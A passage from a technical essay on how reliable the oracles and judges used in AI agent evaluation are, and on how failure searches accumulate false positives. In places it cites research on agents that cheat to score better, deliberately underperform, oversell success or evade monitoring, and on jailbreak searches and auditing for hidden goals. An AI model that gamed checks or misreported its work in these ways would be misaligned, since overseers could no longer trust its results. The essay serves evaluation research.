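| The null run fails, but at least one near-miss passes | 33 |
| The null run passes the database comparison | 24 |

The checker accepted the reference solution and the harmless alternatives in every task. In the 33 tasks in the middle row, it caught only 53% of the near-misses on average, but testing it with only the reference solution and the null run would have revealed no problem. In 23 of the last 24 tasks, the checker had nothing else to compare, so the null run received a full score.

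Each near-miss needs to be checked for an actual error, because damaging a correct run does not always make its result wrong. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Zhang and colleagues cut the reference scripts short or corrupted one of the output files. The official tests accepted 44 of the 133 variants. Of those, 34 still met every requirement, for example because the cut had removed only a line that printed a message. The other 10 exposed real gaps in the tests.

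Near-misses should also include results that are wrong but consistent. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) found that 76 of its 135 final checkers referred only to values computed during the run. Such a checker might compare a refund payment with the amount in the agent's own note, so it would pass a wrong refund of $140 if the note also said $140. The remedy is to have the checker compare results with values from the reference run. A control in which the script writes the same wrong amount everywhere would test whether the checker now catches these errors.

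### Putting defects into the oracle

An oracle that passes all these controls may be sound, or the controls may be too weak to expose its faults. Mutation testing, a standard method in software engineering, helps to tell which. The tester inserts a known defect into the oracle, runs the controls and checks whether any of them detects it. Zhang and colleagues use a simple version, deleting one condition from the checker at a time. If deleting the payment card condition changes no verdict, the controls contain no run that uses the wrong card.

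Chen carried out a fuller audit on three oracles: τ-bench's scoring function in its retail domain, the same code in its airline domain, and an oracle for a synthetic domain. It uses eight checks. Three are known-answer controls:

- The reference solution must pass.
- A run that does nothing must fail, and so must one that only says the required words.
- An accepted alternative spelling of a required answer must pass.

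The other five concern the database and the scoring process:

- Scoring must not change the database.
- Scoring twice must give the same verdict and leave the same database.
- The order in which the program scores the runs must not affect the verdicts.
- If scoring crashes partway, the oracle must restore the database and report the error.
- After the session ends, the database must still hold what the agent left.

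Chen inserted seven classes of defect, in 21 variants, into each of the three oracles, for a total of 63 cases. In six cases, Chen's probes found no difference in behaviour between the altered oracle and the original, so there may have been nothing to detect. The checks caught 54 of the other 57.

| Inserted defect | Cases | Check that no other could replace |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring changes the database and never restores it | 9 | inaction or words alone must fail |
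| Scoring restores the database only if nothing goes wrong | 9 | restore and report after a crash |
| Scoring does not restore the list of recorded actions | 9 | none |
| The verdict depends on the scoring order | 9 | scoring in another order |
| The oracle always passes | 9 | inaction or words alone must fail |
| The oracle ignores the database | 7 | inaction or words alone must fail |
| The oracle accepts only exact text | 5 | an alternative spelling must pass |

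All three misses came from the same variant, which Chen groups with the oracles that always pass. This oracle catches its own errors and hides them. The check meant to detect this makes the oracle crash and tests whether the error reaches the calling program. No error arrived, so the check recorded "not applicable" instead of an alarm, as if there had been no crash. A tester could avoid this by treating "not applicable" as an alarm whenever the check has deliberately caused a crash. The defect could do a lot of harm in a failure search, because unusual configurations are the most likely to crash the scoring code.

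The repaired τ-bench oracle raised no false alarms. But Chen designed all the defects, so 54 out of 57 is not a detection rate for faults that nobody has thought of. Chen also tried to apply the checks to a second, independently built benchmark but failed, because a program outside that benchmark couldn't reconstruct the reference solution's final state from its logs.

### The database reset in τ-bench

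The first defect in the table was a real one. As mentioned earlier, the scoring function in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) leaves the reference solution's database in place of the agent's. The paper called its comparison of the final database with the goal state "efficient and faithful", and the comparison's verdicts are correct on this point. When *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) replayed old τ-bench runs through the scoring function, a good run passed and copies with a corrupted database entry or a wrong answer failed.

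Suppose the refund agent ends the conversation without paying. The scoring function correctly returns a failure, but the database now contains the reference solution's $90 refund. If a second program scores the run after the session ends, it finds this refund and records a pass.

τ-bench's own runner uses the first verdict and never reads the database again, so the defect didn't affect it. Chen's program scored runs separately after each session. Chen accordingly calls this an integration failure and makes no claim that τ-bench inflates its own results. Scoring one finished run twice would have revealed the problem, because the second reading starts from the wrong database.

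Chen couldn't repeat the 4,320 affected runs because the model provider offered no way to reproduce them, so Chen replayed the recorded tool calls on a clean database. The replay reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool responses character for character. It also gave the original verdict for all 137 runs that had reached the step limit and so had never triggered the reset. In the replay, the number of runs that passed the database comparison fell from 4,194 to 2,883. Overall success, which also requires the right text in the replies, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

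The correction differed between agents.

| Agent | Recorded success | Success after replay |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

After the correction, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third. Its original lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was too small to be meaningful, but both Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Max were clearly ahead of it in the corrected results. The difference between the two Qwen models could be due to chance. The runs cover only 30 retail tasks and one provider, so they don't establish which model is better in general.

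Every error recorded a failure as a pass. The corrected verdicts contain 1,491 failures, of which the faulty scoring had reported 247 and passed 1,244. Its sensitivity was 17%, while its specificity and precision were both 100%. A search using it would have missed about five in six failures, and reading the flagged runs would not have exposed the defect, because all of them were real failures. A scripted null run would have exposed it, because Chen shows that the faulty code recorded a database pass for an agent that only said goodbye.

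### Checking tests that a model has written

When a search writes its own tasks and checkers, the tester has to repeat the controls for each new pair. Huang and colleagues automated this in ProbeAgent. Over 1,451 rounds of building tests, the execution controls (the reference solution and the null run) rejected 349 candidates. A reviewing model then read the instructions and checker of each remaining candidate and rejected 638 (58%) of them.

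The most common finding, in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. The controls can't detect a shortcut that neither the reference solution nor the null run attempts. In 323 rounds, the checker did not evaluate the outcome the instructions required. This was more common than the unstated requirements mentioned earlier (255). The reviewer also found 92 rounds with instructions an agent couldn't follow as written and 51 in which the environment revealed the solution. One round could have several of these defects.

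These counts are the reviewer's opinions, so they are only as reliable as the reviewer. In ProbeAgent, GPT-5.6 Sol both builds and reviews the tests. The reviewer works in a separate session and can read files but not run anything. If the model misreads a refund policy while writing a checker, it may well misread the policy the same way while reviewing that checker.

Huang and colleagues examined by hand a random sample of 20 environments that got through. One had a wrong expected value, and five others had an ambiguous output format, such as a checker that required a field order the instructions never mentioned. These six make up 30% of the sample, but with so few environments the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. The ambiguities may not often decide a run, because Huang and colleagues attributed only 1.9% of the 940 failures they classified to formatting.

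They also re-ran the reference solutions in nine environments where every tested agent had failed, and all nine passed. This rules out some broken tasks, but a checker with an unfair requirement usually still accepts the reference solution, as the SWE-bench audits showed.

The paper reports no human check of the 638 rejections. If the reviewer wrongly rejected many sound tests, this would narrow the search, though it would not add spurious failures. A reviewer that mistakes difficult tasks for unfair ones would remove the tests most likely to reveal a weakness.

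Work by Zhang and colleagues suggests that such mistakes could be common. They had a model audit the checkers for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, and it reported 723 suspected defects. A second model tried to refute each report, with instructions to reject it if there was any doubt, and only 158 remained. Most of the rejected reports described intended behaviour or exaggerated a minor problem. ProbeAgent did not have a second model try to refute its reviewer's conclusions.

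Zhang and colleagues then turned 70 of the surviving reports into solutions and ran them. The runs confirmed 36 reports and refuted 2. One solution failed to run, and the other 31 tests were inconclusive because the reference solution itself had not earned full marks. One confirmed defect was in a data-processing checker that gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". They also tested the auditing model on one checker written to be correct and one with a planted defect. The model found no defects in the first and found the planted defect in the second. A tester could check ProbeAgent's reviewer the same way, using a few dozen planted defects and as many sound tests.

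### Known answers for judges

Scripted controls work for language-model judges too. Zhang and colleagues examined 500 tasks in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, and tested the judge that scores all of them. The judge compares an agent's answer with a list of facts and is supposed to accept numbers within 5% of the correct value.

| What the judge received | What it should do | Tasks with an error |
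|---|---|---|
| The same input twice, at temperature 0 | give the same verdict | 72 |
| A correct paraphrase of the reference answer | accept | 47 |
| Numbers 4% off | accept | 100 |
| Numbers 6% off | reject | 40 |

Code could have applied the 5% rule without error, so this is another question to take away from the judge.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tests a judge on whole runs by editing them into matched pairs. In one pair, the faulty version adds a claim about an action that the agent never took, and the control version adds a claim that the log supports. For the refund agent, the false claim might be "I have cancelled your subscription" and the supported claim "I have checked your order". Without the control version, a judge that flagged every reply with an extra sentence would appear to detect all false claims.

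Edited runs can only contain faults the tester thought of. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026), which tests judges of software diagrams, found that inserted defects and human labels measure different things and that a judge can do well on one and badly on the other. Testers can use inserted defects to compare prompts and models quickly, but people still have to assess false alarms and ambiguous cases.

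### Building a calibration set

The tester can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which is a collection of runs that both people and the judge have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses these two rates to correct reported results. It treats the human labels as correct, and assumes that the annotators agree or settle their disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance.

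For the refund agent, the annotators should be people who apply the shop's policy in their daily work. At least two should label each run independently, using the tool responses and the final database, before they see the judge's verdict. The order matters because annotators in the study by Rosset and colleagues reversed about a sixth of their verdicts after reading the judge's reasoning. If the labels for a run differ, a third person can decide, or a larger panel can vote.

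The tester should also keep each annotator's vote. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, compared its judge with the majority vote of five annotators on 100 runs. The judge flagged 9 of the 26 runs that the majority considered acceptable, a specificity of only 65%. But on 8 of those 9, one or two annotators had also seen a violation. On the 68 runs where all five annotators agreed, the judge differed from them only once. Most of its apparent errors are therefore disagreements about what counts as a violation, and a clearer policy might settle more of them than a better judge would.

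A random sample may contain too few failures to measure sensitivity. If 10% of runs fail, 300 labelled runs will include about 30 failures, and a judge that flags 27 of them could have a true sensitivity between 74% and 97%. To find more failures, the tester can label extra runs that the judge has flagged, but then has to adjust the estimates for this selection. ScopeBench did this in a second audit of 50 flagged and 50 passed runs, all of which had failed a mechanical check. An expert found violations in 36 of the flagged runs and none of the passed ones, so the judge had passed 50 of the 64 acceptable runs, a specificity of 78%. Passed runs were more common in the full set, and weighting for this raised the specificity to 90.5%.

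### How many labels a judge needs

Suppose the judge correctly passes 95 of 100 runs that people consider free of failures. The estimated specificity is 95%, but a judge with a somewhat higher or lower true specificity could easily have produced the same result. Wilson's formula, a standard one for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.95), n is the number of runs (100) and z is 1.96. The interval is roughly 89% to 98%. The table shows what this interval implies for a search with 900 good runs.

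| Good runs labelled | Correct passes | Plausible specificity | Spurious failures expected in 900 good runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 76% to 99% | 8 to 213 |
| 100 | 95 | 89% to 98% | 19 to 101 |
| 400 | 380 | 92% to 97% | 29 to 68 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 93% to 96% | 34 to 59 |

If the search also contains 100 real failures and the judge finds 90 of them, an estimate based on 100 labels can't determine whether 82% or only 47% of the judge's reports are real. The step-checking judge that Mohammadi tested flagged none of 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%.

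These intervals also assume that the labelled runs resemble the ones the judge will grade in the search. They often don't, because the search deliberately changes the environment. A judge calibrated on ordinary refund conversations might treat a payment timeout error in the log as proof of failure, even if the agent recovered from it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this kind of problem in judges that decide whether a model's response is harmful. Judges that were highly accurate on ordinary validation data were often less accurate on responses produced under attack, and their accuracy depended heavily on the combination of attack and model.

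The calibration set should include runs from every agent the tester wants to compare, with the same kinds of timeouts, edited records and rewritten policies that the search will use. A program can produce these runs in a short trial by picking configurations at random.

Covering all these combinations takes many labels. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) divides runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and how heavily the agent used tools. It relies on a group only if the calibration set contains at least five labelled runs of each outcome in that group. With 600 labels, the qualifying groups covered on average 21% of the runs to be judged, and with 4,800 labels they covered 80%. Extrapolating to fill the gaps is risky. In one worked example, extrapolating from short runs gave 43.1%, when the true value was 52.5%. A tester who has only a few hundred labels can use broader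 groups, at the risk of averaging over real differences, or restrict the search to the kinds of configuration that the labels cover.

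## How searching against an imperfect oracle accumulates errors

An oracle with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity can work tolerably well when one run in ten is a real failure. A search usually looks for rarer failures, and it also tries many times, favours the worst-looking results and uses the oracle's verdicts to decide where to look next. Each of these can make the resulting list of failures less reliable than the oracle's error rates suggest.

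### Rare failures

Suppose a search runs the refund agent once in each of 10,000 configurations, and the agent fails in 200 of them. The oracle flags 90% of these failures, which is 180. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 good runs, which is 490. The search therefore reports 670 failures, of which only 27% are real. This gives a failure rate of 6.7% instead of the true 2%.

To get a general formula, write π for the share of runs that really fail, s for the sensitivity and c for the specificity. Among N runs, Nπ are real failures, and the oracle flags sNπ of them. The other N(1 − π) runs are good, and the oracle flags (1 − c)N(1 − π) of those. Dividing the real flags by all flags cancels N:

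precision = sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

The denominator is the failure rate that the search reports. If the agent never fails, π is zero and the reported rate is 1 − c, which is 5% for this oracle.

| True failure rate | Reported failure rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 27% |
| 0.5% | 5.4% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% |

From the first row to the last, the agent becomes 100 times more reliable, but the reported failure rate falls by less than two thirds.

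Improving the oracle's sensitivity hardly raises its precision. Catching all 200 failures in the 10,000 configurations would raise it from 27% to 29%, while halving the false flags would raise it to 42%. To reach 90%, the oracle could wrongly flag only 20 of the 9,800 good runs, a specificity of 99.8%.

The error rates in this example are realistic for current judges. METR (2025) prompted language models to act as monitors and identify which of 10,919 agent runs involved cheating to get a better score or deliberately performing badly. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the runs with such behaviour.

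Low failure rates are realistic too. In Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, judges looked for severe misbehaviour in 8,600 transcripts of real coding work. In a public dataset, they flagged 1.8% of transcripts for overselling success and 1.9% for evading monitoring. In Transluce's own transcripts, both figures were 0.1% or lower. These judges must have wrongly flagged far fewer than 5% of good runs, or the reported rates would have been higher. But even a 1% false-flag rate would account for about half of the flags for each behaviour in the public dataset.

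Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, measured how low precision can get. They reworded 97 harmful requests into 1,836 versions and sent each version to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Three classifier models voted on whether each reply complied. In 312 cases, a model had refused the original request but, according to the majority, complied with the new version. Three researchers read all of these cases and confirmed 19, a precision of 6.1%. The other 293 were only about 8% of the 3,672 replies, but they far outnumbered the confirmed failures.

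Some of those 293 cases were spurious because the rewording changed what the request asked for, much as a search can break a task. Moshood and colleagues generated all the versions without using the models' replies, so precision can fall this low even when the verdicts don't guide the search.

### Repeated tries

Many searches make several attempts at each task and report a failure if the oracle flags any of them. If the oracle wrongly flags a share f of good runs, independently each time, the probability of at least one false flag in k tries is

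1 − (1 − f)^k

| Tries | False-flag rate of 1% | False-flag rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

A search that makes 100 tries at each of 50 tasks would report failures on about 32 of the tasks even if the agent never failed and the oracle was right 99% of the time. An agent tested 100 times per task will look much worse than an equally good one tested 10 times per task.

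More tries make it more likely that a search will report a failure, but they don't make the first report more likely to be correct. Suppose the agent really fails in 0.1% of runs, and the oracle flags all of those and 1% of the good runs. A search that stops at the first flag will then have found a real failure only about 9% of the time, whether the flag comes on the fifth try or the five-hundredth.

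*REPRO* (2026) presents a search for prompts that get models to comply with requests they should refuse. It explains that when the judge wrongly accepts a reply, the search records the case as solved and never examines it again. The mistake becomes part of the result and doesn't show up as variation around it. *REPRO* reports success rates of 100% but cautions that these depend on its judge. A check of stored replies from 5 of its 36 target models found no false positives. The paper still treats the share of false discoveries as an open question, because the same judge had steered the search.

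### Selecting the highest score

Some oracles give a severity score instead of a yes-or-no verdict, and the search keeps the highest-scoring runs. The scores are noisy, and a run is more likely to be kept if noise raised its score. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse, a term that *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits to Smith and Winkler (2006). The estimate for the option selected as best tends to be too high, even if the estimates are unbiased before the selection.

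Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the size of the effect. Let each score be the sum of a true severity and independent noise, both normally distributed, with the noise averaging zero. Then a run with a given score has an expected true severity of

average + (score − average) × V / (V + W)

where V is the variance of the true severity and W is the variance of the noise. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. With an average severity of 40, a run that scores 80 has an expected true severity of 60. Measured from the average, it is half as severe as it looks.

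The next table applies this to the highest-scoring of 1,000 runs whose true severity has a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Apparent severity above average | Expected true severity above average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 | 36 | 29 |
| 10 | 46 | 23 |
| 20 | 72 | 14 |

As the noise increases, the selected run appears more severe but is actually less severe. When the noise and the true severity have equal variances, the search selects a run that is only 23 points above average in severity and misses the most severe one, which would typically be 32 points above. Searching longer widens the gap between the selected run's apparent and true severity. Among 10,000 runs, the top-scoring one would appear 54 points more severe than average but actually be 27 points more severe.

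The noise can come from the judge or, when each configuration gets only a few runs, from the agent's own chance failures. *SAGE* (2026) describes an agent-guided search for better prompts that promoted the best-looking prompt in each cycle, and the measured gains added up to 29.4%. The paper calls this figure optimistically biased and shrinks each gain towards the average by the same kind of fraction. The correction is large because the noise was larger than the real differences between prompts.

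### When verdicts steer the search

Selection does more damage when the search uses one round's verdicts to plan the next. Suppose a search can test the refund agent in two regions, each a group of similar configurations. In region A, the payment tool times out after sending the money, and the agent pays twice in 5% of runs. The oracle flags every double payment there and nothing else. In region B, the agent offers store credit, which the policy allows, and never fails, but the oracle wrongly flags 20% of runs.

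The search has 1,000 runs per round. It splits the first 1,000 equally, then divides each later round in proportion to the flags from the round before.

| Round | Runs in A | Runs in B | Real failures found | Spurious failures | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 25 | 100 | 20% |
| 2 | 200 | 800 | 10 | 160 | 6% |
| 3 | 59 | 941 | 3 | 188 | 1.5% |

In three rounds, the search reports 486 failures, of which 38 are real. If it had ignored the verdicts and kept the equal split, it would have reported 375, of which 75 would have been real. Yet the adaptive search seems to improve when judged only by the number of flags, because the reported failure rate rises from 12.5% to 17% and then 19%.

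The oracle flags runs in B four times as often as runs in A, so the ratio of runs in B to runs in A quadruples each round. Smaller differences also accumulate. If the oracle flagged 6% of runs in B and 5% in A, the ratio would grow by a factor of 1.2 each round and exceed 6 to 1 after ten rounds. Splitting some of the runs equally between the regions limits this imbalance. If the search always splits a fifth of its runs equally, region A gets at least 100 runs in every round, including about 5 real failures.

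Missed failures cause the opposite problem. Suppose region C contains angry customers, the agent invents promises to them in 20% of runs, and the judge catches only a tenth of these failures. Region D contains the timeouts again. The agent makes double payments there in 5% of runs, and the oracle flags all of them. This time the oracle never flags a good run.

| Round | Runs in C | Runs in D | Real failures that occur | Failures flagged |
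|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 125 | 35 |
| 2 | 286 | 714 | 93 | 41 |
| 3 | 138 | 862 | 71 | 46 |

The agent fails four times as often in region C as in region D, but the search moves to D because the oracle flags more runs there. Every reported failure is real, and the search reports more of them each round, so the problem is visible only in the runs from C that the oracle passed.

### Random and systematic errors

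Whether an oracle's errors attract the search depends on how they are distributed. Suppose the oracle wrongly flags 10% of good runs, whether or not they involve store credit. In the first round, the search finds 25 real failures and about 98 spurious ones, so its precision is 20%, the same as with the earlier oracle. But this oracle flags 14.5% of the runs in A and 10% of those in B, so the search moves towards the double payments in A, whereas the earlier oracle led it away from them. The search finds 25, 30 and 34 real failures in the three rounds, and its precision rises to 26%.

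Whether a judge's mistakes are random or systematic also determines whether repetition helps. For example, two judges might each wrongly flag 10% of good runs. The first makes random mistakes, so it has a 10% chance of flagging any good run each time it reads it. The second makes systematic mistakes, always flagging the 10% of good runs that mention store credit.

| Method | Random errors | Systematic errors |
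|---|---|---|
| One call | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of three calls | 2.8% | 10% |
| Majority of five calls | 0.9% | 10% |

Both judges have the same measured specificity on a calibration set with one verdict per run, but the tester can tell them apart by calling each judge twice on every run. Among 1,000 good runs, the first judge will flag about 10 both times, and the second will flag 100 both times.

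Code checkers make mostly systematic errors, since the same code normally gives the same verdict on the same run. Running the agent again may not help either, because if it offers store credit again, the oracle will wrongly flag that run too.

### Optimising against reward models

The same problem appeared earlier in the training of language models. A reward model is trained to predict which of two replies people would prefer, and developers use its score to improve another model. In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised replies against these, and checked the results with the gold model.

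In one method, called best-of-n, a program generates n replies and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described it with the formula

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection has moved away from the model's usual replies, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and selecting harder after that makes the replies worse. They chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

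Simple noise like that in the severity example can't explain the fall, because with such noise a higher score always means a higher expected true value, even if the gain is smaller than it looks. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or some other mechanism contributed. One possibility is systematic error, where selection picks out replies that the small reward model consistently overrates. By analogy, a failure search that keeps raising a judge's severity score could find configurations that score as more severe but are actually milder.

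Later researchers reduced this problem, but did not eliminate it, by combining several reward models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much additional training data helps. In their theory, the best achievable true reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labelled comparisons, so going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 would raise it by only about 40%. Their experiments, which used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, fitted this pattern well. The pattern also held, slightly less closely, when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

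Labelling more runs to train a better judge may therefore bring diminishing returns if the search optimises hard against that judge. This is an extrapolation, because these experiments selected single replies by reward score and did not search for agent failures.

### A human audit of safety judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) compared judges' and people's labels for the output of automated attacks, which search for inputs that make a chat model produce harmful replies. Five attacks targeted four open models, and a first judge scored every reply. People then reviewed 6,642 of the replies it had flagged and labelled 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so the first judge's precision on this sample was 22%. (The paper prints the harmful and harmless percentages the wrong way round.)

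The study then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies. Half the replies were harmful, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the judges scored close to that. Changing the threshold at which a judge calls a reply harmful didn't solve the problem. On replies from Llama-3.1-8B, one judge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

One attack generates up to 10,000 replies to a request and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful, which gives the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake. Another uses a judge's score to improve its input step by step. The other attacks depend less on a judge. To correct the reported success rates, the study multiplied each one by the judge's precision for that attack. After this correction, the attack with the most samples fell from first place to last for one target model.

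An attack with a lower reported success rate can have a higher corrected rate. In a hypothetical example, one attack has a reported rate of 90% and a precision of 20%, so its corrected rate is 18%. Another has a reported rate of 50% and a precision of 60%, so its corrected rate is 30%.

The simple correction may be too large for attacks that produce many flagged replies to the same request. If each of ten flagged replies has an independent 20% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 89%. The study therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies instead of stopping at the first. But if the judge makes the same mistake each time, all ten could be harmless.

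Human labellers didn't consistently rate replies as more harmful after further optimisation. The study suggests that how it selected replies may partly explain this. The first judge had already removed most refusals, so even the early replies in the sample were relatively harmful.

That selection also lowers the measured accuracy of the other judges, because it removed most of the easy cases. Suppose a judge correctly passes 900 obvious refusals and classifies 55 of 100 difficult replies correctly. Its accuracy is 95.5% on all 1,000 replies but only 55% on the difficult ones. The lower figure is the relevant one for a judge that checks another judge's flags, but it doesn't measure how well judges work in general. The study also can't show how many harmful replies the first judge missed, since nobody labelled the replies it had passed.

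The results may not apply to agents for two other reasons. The targets were chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and people labelled single replies instead of long runs with tool calls. The judges were older safety classifiers, such as LlamaGuard-3, and a current general-purpose model with a detailed rubric might do much better.

### Panels that share errors

A panel of judges corrects fewer mistakes when the judges share a weakness. If three judges each wrongly flag 10% of good runs independently, a majority vote wrongly flags only 2.8%. But suppose 5% of good runs mislead all three judges, perhaps because those runs mention store credit, and each judge's remaining mistakes are independent. Each judge still wrongly flags 10% of good runs, but the panel now wrongly flags 5.8%. Adding more judges with the same weakness can't bring the panel's rate below 5%.

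*A Coin Flip for Safety* found strong signs that judges share errors. It tested each judge on the replies that all the other judges had misclassified. If their errors were independent, each judge should have been about as accurate on these replies as it was overall. Instead, judges that were 51% to 59% accurate overall got only 17% to 30% of these replies right. For several kinds of harmful request, the judges agreed almost unanimously with each other but consistently disagreed with the human labels. Their average scores didn't clearly correlate with the human ratings either.

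The judges in the study by Moshood and colleagues also voted as a panel of three, and humans rejected 94% of the cases the majority flagged.

A high rate of agreement can mean very little when one verdict is much more common than the other. If two judges each pass 95% of runs and choose them completely at random, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of runs. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

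kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the two random judges, kappa is zero. *AdversaBench* (2026), which uses three judges to confirm failures and a fourth to settle disagreements, notes that judges can agree often and still have a kappa near zero when most cases are failures. The same is true when failures are rare. Kappa can't detect shared mistakes, because two judges that are always wrong about the same runs agree perfectly.

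### Evidence from searches directed by language models

Most evidence on how often adaptive searches report false findings comes from models that don't use tools. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods in which one language model looks for patterns in another's behaviour. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Some methods worked through a fixed list of questions. In others, such as an "investigator agent" that kept a research log, the searching model used earlier answers to choose its next questions.

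Madras and colleagues checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries. Depending on the method, about 40% to nearly 100% of the reported patterns were false. None of the methods used a statistical test, so the searching model could report a pattern based on a few chance examples. When Madras and colleagues reserved half of the query budget for testing the reported patterns, the share of false discoveries fell to around their target of 10%, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average. Madras and colleagues suspect their statistical procedure was stricter than necessary, because it requires the tester to fix the maximum number of patterns in advance.

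Their own method, DISCO, adapts to the number of patterns that the search tests, but it limits how much of its results the search can use. In one version, the model that chooses the next hypothesis receives only the earlier hypotheses, how often the program has tested each one and a rough category for the strength of the evidence. It does not receive the target's replies. The model is restricted this way because the statistical guarantee holds only if the number of hypotheses does not depend on the details of the evidence. DISCO found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same 10% limit on false discoveries.

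These experiments involved text and image models, and the main source of error was generalising from too few examples. The experiments don't show how often a judge misreads long agent runs, or whether a search tends to favour the runs it misreads.

There is little direct evidence from searches that test agents or look for rare misbehaviour. The research group Transluce uses reinforcement learning to train investigator agents to find situations in which a model shows a certain behaviour. According to the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a rubric both describes the behaviour and supplies the training reward. Any reply that the rubric wrongly counts as a match therefore earns a reward, which creates the conditions for the feedback problem. Measuring how often this happens in practice requires human labels.

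Anthropic has tested auditing agents on models with deliberately inserted flaws. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that these agents uncovered a model's hidden goal and other concerning behaviour. Because the testers know which flaws they inserted, they can tell whether the search missed any of them. It is harder to tell whether an unexpected report is false, because the model may also have flaws that nobody inserted.

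ProbeAgent comes closest to the refund example, because it searches for failures of agents that use tools. Huang and colleagues classified 940 of its reported failures and considered 95.0% substantive, while 3.1% concerned the program around the model and the rest concerned formatting. This classification doesn't establish that the checker was right each time. They also checked 20 generated environments by hand and found six with wrong or ambiguous requirements, which suggests that some of the failures classified as substantive may be spurious.

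They also used sibling tasks to test 119 explanations of failures, and 48 of the explained errors did not recur in any sibling task. This could happen if the original failure was spurious or due to chance, if the explanation was wrong, or if the weakness was limited to one task. A recurring error may also be spurious if the sibling tasks use the same faulty checker.

Neither result shows whether precision falls as the search proceeds. To find out, people could label 50 flagged runs from the first round of a search and 50 from the last. In the example with regions A and B, they would find about 10 real failures in the first sample and probably one or none in the second.

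## Confirming the failures a search reports

The search over 10,000 configurations flagged 670 runs, of which 180 were real failures and 490 were spurious. The tester can run five checks on such a list before engineers act on it.

1. Run the oracle again on the same run. This removes flags that a judge raised by chance.
2. Run the agent again in the same configuration. This separates failures that the configuration provokes from failures that could have happened anywhere.
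3. Apply a different oracle that the search never used. This removes the first oracle's systematic mistakes, provided the new oracle doesn't repeat them.
4. Check that the task can be solved. This removes runs in which no agent could have passed.
5. Have a person read what is left. This catches mistakes that both oracles make, and cases in which the policy itself is unclear.

The steps are ordered roughly from least to most work, except that the second step, the reruns, can take more work than the two after it. Eight reruns for each of 670 flags is 5,360 agent runs, more than half as many as the whole search. If that is too many, the tester can apply the different oracle first and rerun only the configurations that it also judges to be failures.

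### Judging the same run again

Having the judge read flagged runs a second time removes only random errors. If the judge has a 5% chance of flagging a good run on each reading, about 25 of the 490 spurious flags remain after the second, but all the systematic ones remain, such as those for store credit. With a code checker, scoring a run twice mainly exposes faults in the scoring process, such as the database reset in τ-bench.

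A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Huang and colleagues had ProbeAgent's judges score reference solutions 225 times across 72 environments, and the scores never varied. But reference solutions are correct, so this is weak evidence that the judges are consistent on doubtful runs, and it doesn't show whether the environments require the right thing.

Judging a run again also can't show whether the agent fails consistently. If the agent paid the $90 twice, a hundred correct readings of the log confirm only that it made the double payment in that one run. Its failure rate in that configuration could still be 1% or 100%.

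Playing back a recording has the same limitation. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records every model call, tool call and routing decision in a run and can return the recorded outputs without calling the model. All six of its test incidents, including one in which an agent takes the refund amount from the order number, came out identical in 20 playbacks, though the recorded "model" was a simple simulation. Playback is useful for testing a repair. For example, the tool can return the model's recorded decision to pay and run a new version of the payment tool live, to see whether it blocks the payment. But playback can't show how often the model would make that decision again.

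### How many reruns are enough

The tester measures that by restoring the environment's starting state and running the agent and the simulated customer again from the beginning. A single rerun provides little evidence because, as Huo and colleagues point out, an agent test can pass once and fail the next time with nothing changed.

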